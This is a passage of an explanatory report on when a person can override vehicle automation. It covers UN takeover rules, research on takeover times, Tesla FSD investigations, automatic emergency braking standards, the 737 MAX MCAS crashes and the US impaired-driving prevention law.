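Higher speed also changes where the car may stop. The original version of the regulation limited the system to 60 km/h. The current version allows higher speeds only if the system can change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. A system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its lane. At any speed, the 10 seconds are a legal minimum for the system and do not measure how quickly people take over.

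### Driver assistance: the driver can always step in

Driver assistance has a simpler rule, because the person never stops being the driver. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It defines them as assisting "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time", and an override as any action on the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission that temporarily intervenes in the assistance.

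A Level 2 driver does not have to prove they are paying attention before they can override the system. While it is assisting, the system monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both, and it stops the car if the driver ignores its warnings. Regulation 171 acknowledges that this monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

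Changes to these rules in 2026 alter what the driver's right to step in means in practice. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* reports that a UN working party backed "system-initiated manoeuvres", such as overtaking, without explicit confirmation from the driver. During these manoeuvres, drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on other roads, including city streets. In both cases the system checks that the driver is looking ahead.

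When the system needs confirmation to overtake, the car stays in its lane unless the driver confirms. Without that step, the car overtakes unless the driver notices the indicator, judges the gap and intervenes before it crosses the line. The driver can physically override the system in both cases, but in the second has a say in the manoeuvre only by doing so in time.

The European Transport Safety Council objects that the changes put the marketing of new features first. The regulation's own introduction lends some support to this concern, with a warning that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better. The gaze check only partly addresses this, because a driver can look straight ahead without following what the car is about to do.

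### The 2026 UN rules and their legal status

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. The UN's vehicle forum adopted much broader global rules in its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These rules exist in two parallel versions, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Regulation 185 applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

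Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, starting a six-month objection period that runs to the end of January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object by then, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. Countries that object are not bound by it, and those that agree may still postpone applying it. S&P Global reported after the June vote that the rules should come into force within a month, which does not fit this timetable for Regulation 185.

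The global technical regulation belongs to a different agreement, from 1998, whose members include the United States, and it takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments by the US road safety regulator, says each member is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it. A country that concludes it cannot do so has to notify the UN forum and explain why. Transport Canada describes a stronger duty, an obligation to develop national regulations that include all or part of the text. In the United States, NHTSA is for now updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The UN rules as they stand therefore give the woman in Austin no right to override anything.

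The new rules also differ from Regulation 157 in method. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum in March that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Regulation 157 sets fixed times of 4 seconds for escalation and 10 seconds before the stop, whereas the October 2026 proposals to amend the new rules refer to "the time available for transition", which presumably depends on the situation.

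### Handover to a fallback user

The new rules call the handover a "deactivation procedure", which either the user or the system can start. The user has to be "suitably engaged" for it to succeed. Under the text adopted in June, this involves looking at the area relevant to the driving task and touching the steering wheel. If the handover fails, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop, which the UN now calls a "mitigated risk condition".

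A Level 3 car that meets a police diversion may hand control back to the driver. Under a proposal for the draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car must still respond appropriately to the officer during the handover, so it could not drive through a roadblock even if the driver is slow to take over.

Several parts of the deactivation procedure remain unclear. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Some would bring the new rules closer to the detail of Regulation 157, and others would depart from it.

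| Point | Regulation 157 | October 2026 proposals for the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating the warning | Within 4 seconds | When the user does not re-engage within an expected time |
| Films and games | Stop on built-in displays at the takeover request | Stop at the start of the procedure, if the car provides them and permits them only during automated driving |
| Where the user looks | Road ahead or mirrors; head movement can also count | Any of several areas relevant to driving, instead of one |
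| Hands | Holding the wheel | In a position to operate the controls, instead of touching the wheel |
| Giving up control | The system switches off once the conditions are met | The system reduces its control gradually and may increase it again |
| Nobody takes over | Minimal risk manoeuvre, after 10 seconds at the earliest | A safe stop when the available time runs out; if the user asked for the handover, the system may resume driving instead |

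The gradual handover is probably the most consequential of these. The person and the system would both steer for a few seconds, and the system could take back full control if it detected unsafe driving. This would make it safer when a driver takes over badly, but it would also blur the moment at which the person starts driving, on which British immunity and the Texan definition of an operator both depend. If the car crashed during those seconds, a court would have to work out from its data how much of the steering the person and the system had each done.

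The adopted text does not clearly define when the procedure begins if the system starts the handover. The five sponsors also propose that an advance notice, such as "prepare to take over soon", should not count as the beginning. Otherwise a manufacturer could arguably include the notice in the time it gives the user, and a driver still finishing an email would have less time than the rules intend.

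### Cars and taxis without a fallback user

Some people riding in a car whose automated system needs no fallback user may still want to drive, for example the private owner of a Level 4 car with a steering wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposed clarification that the standard for a safe stop is no lower for such a system than for one with a fallback user. When the system leaves its operating domain, it must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with the traffic rules, whoever is on board.

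The adopted text is less clear about a request from inside the car. According to the sponsors of the October amendments, a reader could wrongly conclude that the system has to begin deactivation whenever a user asks. On that reading, a taxi would have to begin handing over to a passenger who pressed the button for manual driving on the way home from a bar. The proposed wording allows a system without a fallback user to begin the procedure only if it can establish that the person is available to take the role of driver. Under the explanation that accompanies the amendments, the system would also respond to every request to deactivate, though the response could be a refusal. The proposals would have it tell the user promptly when it ends a procedure, and why.

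After a collision, someone may have to move the car before the system can check itself. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let "an appropriate ADS user" take control in that case, and would also let a police officer or other road-safety agent drive the car manually. The right to take control would then belong to whoever is suitable, regardless of who owns the car or paid for the trip.

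The rules on suppressing a vehicle's controls also move away from Regulation 157, which requires that a driver be able to override the system by braking harder than it does, unless that would cause a collision. An amendment to a separate UN braking regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers disable the braking controls while an automated feature is active, so pressing the brake pedal in a driverless taxi may do nothing. The drafting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) shows that negotiators were discussing a provision on "suppression of controls" for the new rules that year.

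There is a reasonable case for this, since a passenger has no duty to watch the road and may press a pedal by accident. But a passenger who correctly sees a danger loses the most direct way of acting on it and has to rely on whatever means of requesting a stop the vehicle offers. The braking amendment accompanies about 90 other changes to UN regulations, some of them for vehicles with no driver controls.

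### What is still open

Regulation 185 may enter into force before governments have settled how a person takes over from a system approved under it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group on the second phase of the rules will first meet in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, and that its draft amendments are due by January 2029. The group decides by consensus. Its topics include activation and deactivation, the fallback user's return to driving, and the switch from automated driving to driver assistance, which Regulation 157 forbids the car to make automatically.

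A guidance document should come before the amendments, with adoption planned for March 2027. It explains the requirements and gives examples, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it adds no new obligations. Until the amendments arrive, manufacturers and approval authorities will have to agree case by case on what a system does when a user requests manual control and the software does not classify that user as ready.

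## Whether a person can take over in time

A right to take control helps only someone who notices the need and can act before the car reaches the hazard. Experiments can test whether people can do that within the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows a fallback user, and how well they drive afterwards. Drivers using supervised driver assistance have to do more, because they often get no request to take over and must spot the problem themselves.

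### Why a backup driver gets worse at the job

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators in industrial plants, made the central argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable. They then leave those operators to watch the automation and handle whatever the designers could not automate. People are bad at keeping watch when little happens. The tasks left to operators are also the hardest, so they need more skill than before, but these tasks now come up too rarely for anyone to stay in practice.

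Unlike the operator of a chemical plant, a driver in doubt can usually brake. This works well on a quiet city street, but stopping on a motorway takes much longer, and a car standing in a lane there is a hazard.

The first problem is attention. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, describe earlier experiments in their simulator at the University of Leeds, where drivers looked at the centre of the road less as the automation did more, and turned to other things such as watching a DVD. Their attention returned when traffic got denser. Researchers call drivers' growing trust in a system that usually works "automation complacency". Laziness is part of the explanation, but people also sustain attention poorly when their only task is to watch. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis by Alexander Eriksson of the University of Southampton, cites research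 on this going back to 1948.

A driver who has looked away also loses track of the situation, and automation can hide a problem while it grows. Eriksson's example is Comair flight 3272, which crashed on its way to Detroit in January 1997 with 29 people on board. Ice had built up on the wings, and as the plane rolled to the left, the autopilot kept turning the control wheel to the right. No alarm sounded when the roll passed 25 degrees, the most the autopilot could command. At 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted within a second, but the roll went from 45 degrees to 140 in less than two seconds. The official investigation suggested that a pilot with a hand on the control wheel would probably have noticed the problem earlier. A car could similarly hide a slowly deflating tyre from its driver by steering to compensate for it.

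Mode confusion means being wrong about which functions are running. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) ran tests on British motorways with a Tesla Model S in which this could easily happen. Pressing the brake switched off both the automated steering and the speed control, but turning the wheel switched off only the steering. A driver who steered around something could reasonably believe that they had taken over completely while the car was still controlling its speed. Regulation 157 guards against this in Level 3 cars by banning an automatic drop to a lesser mode.

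Evidence on fading skill is more indirect. Eriksson points out that airline pilots train regularly in simulators for rare failures and still sometimes fail to recover the aircraft. People who buy an automated car need no extra training. Someone who lets the car do most of the motorway driving will also have less recent practice when the car hands over in bad conditions. Fading skill is a plausible inference from aviation, but measuring it in cars would mean following drivers for years.

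### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover-time measurements, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. Takeover time ran from the request to take over, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. Many experimenters stopped timing once the steering wheel had turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved by 10%, so a mistaken response could also count as a takeover.

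Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across all conditions, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. This fits the most consistent finding, that people take longer when they have more time. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. A slow takeover may be a careful one, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first.

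Several other conditions changed the average:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s longer |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 s longer |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | 1.41 s shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |

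The last row matters a good deal for Level 3 because most of the experiments put the same people through several takeovers, while the owner of a good Level 3 car might go weeks without an unexpected one. That owner's response is probably closer to a participant's first attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which such effects multiply. The baseline takeover time is 2.15 seconds, for someone looking at a screen they are not holding who receives an urgent request with a warning sound. Holding the device multiplies this time by 1.26, a lack of urgency by 1.59, and nearby traffic by 1.20. Together, these give about 5.2 seconds for a person holding a phone in ordinary traffic with no emergency, well under 10 seconds.

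That is still an average, and the researchers warn that crashes come from the outliers. The reported averages are also too low because they leave out people who never responded. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. For these reasons, the researchers say their analysis cannot show what time budget (the time a system allows for the takeover) would be safe.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied non-emergency handovers, which are likely to be more common than emergency ones. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove at 70 mph on a simulated motorway. Every 30 to 45 seconds the system prompted them to take over or hand back control, and they were told to comply only when they felt it was safe. In one of the drives they read *National Geographic* while the car drove. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds without the magazine and 6.1 seconds with it. The slowest takeover without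 the magazine took 25.75 seconds.

Researchers worried that manufacturers would set warning times using experiments on emergencies. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson said that a lead time of about seven seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Such reactions might be acceptable when a crash is imminent, but they create a new danger at an ordinary motorway exit.

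Eriksson and colleagues then repeated the handovers on the M40 and M42 with 12 people in the Tesla. These drivers were quicker, with a median of 3.08 seconds, but they had taken extra driver training for the insurance, were supervising the car with nothing to read, and had a safety driver beside them. Even so, one takeover lasted 15.41 seconds.

| Setting | People | Median takeover | Slowest takeover |
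|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, nothing else to do | 26 | 4.6 s | 25.8 s |
| Simulator, reading a magazine | 26 | 6.1 s | 21.0 s |
| Motorway in a Tesla, supervising | 12 | 3.1 s | 15.4 s |

The takeover times that companies report from real roads are shorter still. Google reported in 2015 that its professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to take over, across 272 events. Because these drivers were employed to watch for failures, the figure is a fair guide to how quickly an alert, trained supervisor can respond, but a poor guide to how quickly a commuter answering email would.

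Newer research still often relies on simulators, and its results still vary. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that holds across situations. Some drivers typically take much longer than most, and times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those measured in simulators.

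### What ten seconds is enough for

Most takeovers in these experiments would fit within the 10 seconds of Regulation 157. Eriksson's figures allow a rough estimate of how many would not. Drivers who were reading took a median of 6.06 seconds, and the middle half of their times spanned 2.39 seconds. Response times tend to follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. If these times do too, about 4% of the reading drivers' takeovers would last longer than 10 seconds. The same calculation gives 0.15% for drivers with no other task.

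The second figure is almost certainly too low, because a curve that narrow would almost never produce the 25.75-second takeover that occurred. The participants were also unusually ready, since they expected a request every minute or so. But nobody hurried them, and the escalating warnings in a real Level 3 car would speed up some of the slow ones. A few per cent is a reasonable guess for people absorbed in reading, and the data do not support anything more precise.

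A driver who takes over late will not necessarily crash, because the car then begins to stop by itself. If the request concerned a motorway exit that the system knew about, the few per cent of drivers who are late will cause some cars to stop where other drivers do not expect it. A sudden hazard is more dangerous, because the car may not detect it 10 seconds ahead.

Simulator studies have set quite different time limits for taking over. *Highly automated driving* (2025) gave people eight seconds to respond and examined which mental abilities were associated with success. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let people sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. The car raised the seat, sounded repeated warnings and gave them 30 seconds before it stopped. The availability checks in Regulation 157 are meant to rule out sleeping, so its 10-second limit is for people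 who are awake.

They also assume that a person holding the wheel and looking ahead can drive. Merat and colleagues tested that assumption with 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive the automation switched off after six minutes, and in the other it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both cases the drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. A car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre in that time. Most of these drivers would have got home safely, but a car that hands over shortly before a narrow lane at roadworks makes the driver steer through it while still unsteady.

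A longer warning helps up to a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers get better as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposes that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues say the method still needs validation in more diverse and real-world driving. The slowest drivers are likely to be the weak point again, because the behaviour of someone who takes 20 seconds is the hardest to predict.

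### Supervised cars on real roads

These measurements are of little use for judging driver assistance, because 486 of the 520 averages in Zhang and colleagues' data came from experiments in which the car asked the person to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no such request. If the software has not recognised a closed lane, it will not warn the driver about it, and the time available starts when the driver sees the cones.

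In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's FSD (Supervised) to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. According to Digital Trends (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and examines whether the software recognises when glare, dust or other airborne obstructions have reduced what its cameras can see, and whether it warns the driver adequately. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA said that the available data raise concerns about both points, including after an update, but it has not yet concluded that the vehicles have a defect.

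A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove against the direction of traffic with FSD on. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the investigation will examine whether drivers had a warning or adequate time to respond. If a car approaches a red light normally and then fails to brake, even an attentive driver may be very close to the junction before realizing that the car will not stop.

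In the crash that drew the most attention this autumn, the driver was probably asleep. Shortly before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where officers were investigating an earlier fatal crash. Flares and cones marked the four closed lanes. The car hit a patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

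Investigators have not independently confirmed that the system was on at the moment of impact, and a driver who was asleep would be a poor witness. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) notes that the California Highway Patrol did not say whether the system had been engaged throughout the incident. The agency has not released the car's model or software version either. The car's logs could settle most of these questions. No one has established that poor visibility played a part, so the crash should not count as evidence in the engineering analysis for now.

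If the driver's account is right, the software failed to respond to a closure full of flares and emergency lights, and the driver monitoring either did not detect that he was asleep or did too little about it. If the system was off, he fell asleep at the wheel, as happens in every make of car.

Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera that follows their face and eyes. According to the owner's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, this monitoring does not activate when something covers the camera, when the light is poor, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway, with two children in the car. Videos like this show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

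### Better monitoring, or no reliance on the person

Regulators have mostly responded by asking for better monitoring. *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (Bocharov and Van Impe, 2024) presents the thinking of the UN group that drafted the rules for driver assistance. The group saw two main risks at Level 2. The system may be so poor that the driver constantly has to intervene, or so good that the driver stops supervising it. To address the second risk, the group proposed safeguards to keep the driver always ready to take over.

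Monitoring does change drivers' behaviour. In the Leeds simulator experiment, the automation switched off when drivers looked away, and around half of them had learned by the third time to keep their eyes on the road. But after those switch-offs, the drivers' gaze stayed erratic for much of the next minute, and their steering was less steady than after a scheduled handover. Switching off the automation because drivers are distracted gives them control when they are least prepared for it. It makes more sense to warn the driver and then stop the car, as UN Regulation 171 requires, although a car with a sleeping driver could still reach the roadworks before it stops.

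The alternative is to design cars that stay safe even if the person inside never takes over. Bainbridge's argument supports this, as do the takeover data, in which some people take so long that no warning shorter than about a minute would be enough for everyone. Regulation 157's rule on blocked lanes already goes some way towards this at Level 3. I think this is very probably the right approach for urgent hazards at that level.

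 Takeover requests would then serve for planned handovers, where a late driver costs a stop on the hard shoulder.

Supervised driver assistance cannot follow that rule, because it depends on the driver for safety. Ending that dependence would mean withdrawing the product or waiting for software that needs no supervision. The dispute over Level 2 is therefore about whether driver complacency cancels the benefit of better software.

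Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver misses one in ten of them, leaving one uncorrected mistake every 10,000 km. The software then becomes ten times better, but the driver, now bored, misses half of its mistakes. That leaves one uncorrected mistake every 20,000 km, so the car is still twice as safe as before. If the driver missed every mistake, the rate would return to one every 10,000 km, so in this example complacency can cancel the improvement but cannot make the car less safe than it was.

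The calculation does not account for who chooses to drive, or when. A driver who would have pulled over to sleep may keep going if the car seems able to cope. Tesla has promoted the system to older people with a video of a 93-year-old who uses it for road trips. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the seniors who would benefit most are often the least able to supervise it. White has a professional interest in such claims, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time, though they recommended testing people over 80. A camera that follows a driver's eyes cannot measure how quickly that driver would brake.

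Better data on this should come from the countries that apply Regulation 171. Under the draft that Bocharov and Van Impe presented, manufacturers would report once a year on safety-critical occurrences, the distance driven with the features switched on, and how often prolonged inattention set off escalating warnings. An approval authority could use these figures to check whether drivers pay less attention as the software improves, and whether crashes rise or fall as attention drops.

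## When the car overrules the person driving

Software can also act against a person who is driving. A car with no automated driving system may sound an alarm, brake by itself or refuse to start, and its driver may disagree each time. (An automated system that suppresses a person's input is a different case, because the software is then doing the driving.)

### Three grades of intervention

What separates these systems is how much the driver can do at the moment they act.

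- **Warning.** The car alerts the driver with a sound, light or vibration and leaves the steering, brakes and power alone.
- **Cancellable intervention.** The car acts, and the driver can stop it there and then with an input such as a press on the accelerator.
- **Non-cancellable intervention.** The car acts, or refuses to move, and nothing the driver does at that moment changes it.

An off switch is a separate matter. A system without one may still yield to the accelerator every time it brakes.

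| System | Where the rule comes from | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that detects distraction | EU, new cars | Warning |
| Intelligent speed assistance | EU, new cars | Warning or cancellable, as the manufacturer chooses |
| Automatic emergency braking | UN Regulation 152 | Cancellable |
| Automatic emergency braking | US standard 127, not yet compulsory | Probably cancellable, but with no dedicated off switch |
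| Stop for an unresponsive driver | UN Regulation 79, on steering | Cancellable |
| Speed limiter ordered by a court | Some US states | Non-cancellable |
| Impaired-driving prevention | US law of 2021 | Undecided |

Popa (2026) reported in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* that the EU camera rule took effect for new cars in July 2026. Speed assistance has been compulsory in every new EU car since July 2024. It reads signs or map data and responds when the car exceeds the limit. The manufacturer can choose a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or an automatic cut in power. Under the EU regulation, the driver must still be able to go faster by pressing the accelerator harder, and to switch the system off until the next start.

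American courts can order a much stricter version of the same technology. Virginia's law, in force since July 2026, lets judges order dangerous speeders to install a device that compares the car's position with a map of speed limits and limits the car's power. Washington State has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2029. Some devices have a button that allows a short burst of extra speed, so drivers can partly override them.

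Stops for unresponsive drivers fit easily in the cancellable grade. If a driver has a heart attack, the car gives warnings, gets no response and then steers itself to a halt. The lack of response justifies the stop, so there is no downside to letting a driver who revives take over.

### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision ahead and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too gently. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) lets the driver interrupt it with "any positive action" showing awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. The manufacturer must give the testing body a list of the actions that count. If the car has an off switch for the system, turning it off must take at least two deliberate actions and must not be possible above 10 km/h, and the system must turn back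 on at the next start.

Regulation 152 also requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. Governments are still adjusting the rule. In September 2025, France submitted a paper on false activation and driver intervention (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN Regulation No. 152*). A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) would require two deliberate actions where switching off stability control also disables emergency braking.

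The American standard is more demanding and gives the driver less control. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out standard 127 as the agency amended it in November 2024. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead. Under the original UN rule, an unladen car that approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h may still hit it at 35 km/h, with about a third of its kinetic energy left. Standard 127 also bans any control whose sole purpose is to switch the system off, except for law enforcement, but allows the system to switch off as a side effect of another function, such as tow mode. Manufacturers choose when and how hard the car brakes, so they can apparently still let the driver cancel a particular stop by pressing the accelerator.

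Carmakers asked for a switch to turn the system off in situations such as parades, racetracks and carrying a kayak that overhangs the windscreen. Volkswagen supplied data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe that met the UN rule. Over 12 million trips, drivers had switched the system off on fewer than 0.005% of them. NHTSA replied that American roads and habits differ too much for the figure to apply in the United States. Even if it did apply, it would weaken both sides' arguments, because allowing a switch that hardly anyone uses would reduce safety only slightly, but most drivers would not miss it either.

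The better objection is that the car may brake when it doesn't need to, and this risk comes partly from the physics. To stop in time, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking *v*/18 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, where *v* is its speed in metres per second, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. That is 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.5 seconds at 100 km/h. At the higher speed, the software must start braking while the driver could still be planning to steer around the obstacle, so a rule requiring full avoidance at high speed also requires earlier and less certain judgements.

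Most of the detailed complaints concern lorries, which standard 127 does not cover. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that lorry drivers blamed overpass shadows and guardrails for false activations, and that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since 2023 after 18 complaints. Some of those lorries stopped completely in a travel lane.

Automatic braking still has a strong safety record. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the back of other vehicles about 50% less often than cars without them. A warning alone cut the rate by 27%. A partnership between carmakers and NHTSA later estimated that automatic braking reduced these crashes by 49%, with the reduction rising from 46% in 2015 to 2017 models to 52% in 2021 to 2023 models.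 Automatic braking is less effective at preventing crashes with pedestrians, especially in the dark.

The automatic emergency braking systems that halved rear-end crashes generally let the driver cancel the braking, so that reduction did not require taking final control away from the driver. Standard 127 mostly adds performance requirements. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, which also reports that a lawsuit over the standard by the carmakers' association has been on hold since February 2025.

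On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, it explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and asked the public for data on false braking. Two years earlier, it had called the harm from false positives speculative. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the Transportation Department is also speeding up the deployment of driverless cars that rely on automatic braking.

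### The Boeing 737 MAX

The hard case from aviation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the wing's angle to the airflow.

On October 29, 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight out of Jakarta. MCAS, the plane's automated flight control software, kept pushing the nose down, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea. All 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, another bad reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed with 157 people on board.

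Pilots could in principle override MCAS, either by reversing it with thumb switches on the control column or by cutting power to the stabiliser motor with two switches between the pilots. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software started again five seconds after each correction, and pulling back on the column, as pilots do when the nose drops, did not stop it. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but at their speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. When the electric power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

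A right to cancel is of little use unless the person knows the system exists, recognises what it is doing, and has a control that works in the time left. Boeing's changes to MCAS addressed most of these problems. The system now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once per event, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

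Emergency braking in cars is inherently much safer because a car, unlike a plane, can stop. A false activation usually lasts a few seconds and ends with a slow or stationary car. That is dangerous on a motorway, but drivers know to press the accelerator without reading the manual. The regulation's list of "positive actions" is therefore valuable, provided it includes what people actually do when a car brakes for no reason. Standard 127 also requires the car to detect faults in its emergency braking, including obstructed sensors, and to notify the driver.

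### The 2021 law and the "kill switch"

In November 2021 Congress ordered the most far-reaching intervention of all. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act requires a federal safety standard for technology that stops impaired people from driving new cars. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, reproduces the definition. The technology must do at least one of two things:

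- monitor the driver's performance passively, identify accurately whether the driver may be impaired, and "prevent or limit" the car's operation if so
- detect passively and accurately whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, and "prevent or limit" operation if it is

"Passively" means without any action from the driver, which excludes the breath-test interlocks that states impose on convicted drunk drivers.

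Section 24220 includes no remote shut-off and gives the police no access, as even a critic of the law, Fix (2026), concedes in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was therefore wrong to write that the law would let the government control people's cars, a claim reported in The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Representative Scott Perry argued more narrowly that a car able to shut itself down is a small technical step from one the government can shut down, as Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* reports. That is a reason for the rule to prohibit government shut-off. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving says the law does not authorise collecting or sharing driver data, but the law does not necessarily forbid either.

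Representative Thomas Massie argues that the dashboard becomes "your judge, your jury, and your executioner", and Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026) quotes him asking how a driver would appeal. His objection holds up against the text of Section 24220, which provides no appeal and no override. But the section accepts technology that only limits the car, so NHTSA could still write a rule that allows a slow drive home.

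There is no rule yet. The statute set a deadline of November 2024 and allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 comments, but had proposed nothing by late October 2026, according to Fix. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against stripping the provision's funding, and 57 Republicans voted with the majority. A separate repeal bill was waiting for a committee vote in February.

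NHTSA's main reason for the delay is accuracy. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors. Its figures imply more than that, because 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. If the technology were equally accurate with sober and impaired drivers, and checked every trip, the results would be:

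| Accuracy | Sober trips blocked per day | Share of blocked drivers who are sober |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.2 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 620,000 | 64% |
| 99.99% | 62,000 | 15% |

Sober drivers outnumber drunk ones so heavily that even a very good detector would mostly stop sober people. Errors would also fall repeatedly on the same drivers. Someone whose eye movements or skin the sensor misreads might fail the check every morning. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

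### The case for an intervention nobody can cancel

The argument for the non-cancellable grade needs five premises:

1. Some drivers are about to cause serious harm, often to other people.
2. Software can recognise those cases more reliably than the driver can.
3. If drivers can cancel, they will often do so when the intervention is most needed.
4. Wrong interventions that nobody can cancel do less harm than the right ones prevent.
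5. The state may impose this on drivers who have not agreed to it.

Nobody seriously disputes the premise about harm. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes that involved a driver over the legal alcohol limit. The premise about reliability holds for emergency braking in the last second before a crash, when a person is too slow, and fails for impairment detection today. (Pushed far enough it would support banning human driving altogether, which is a separate dispute.)

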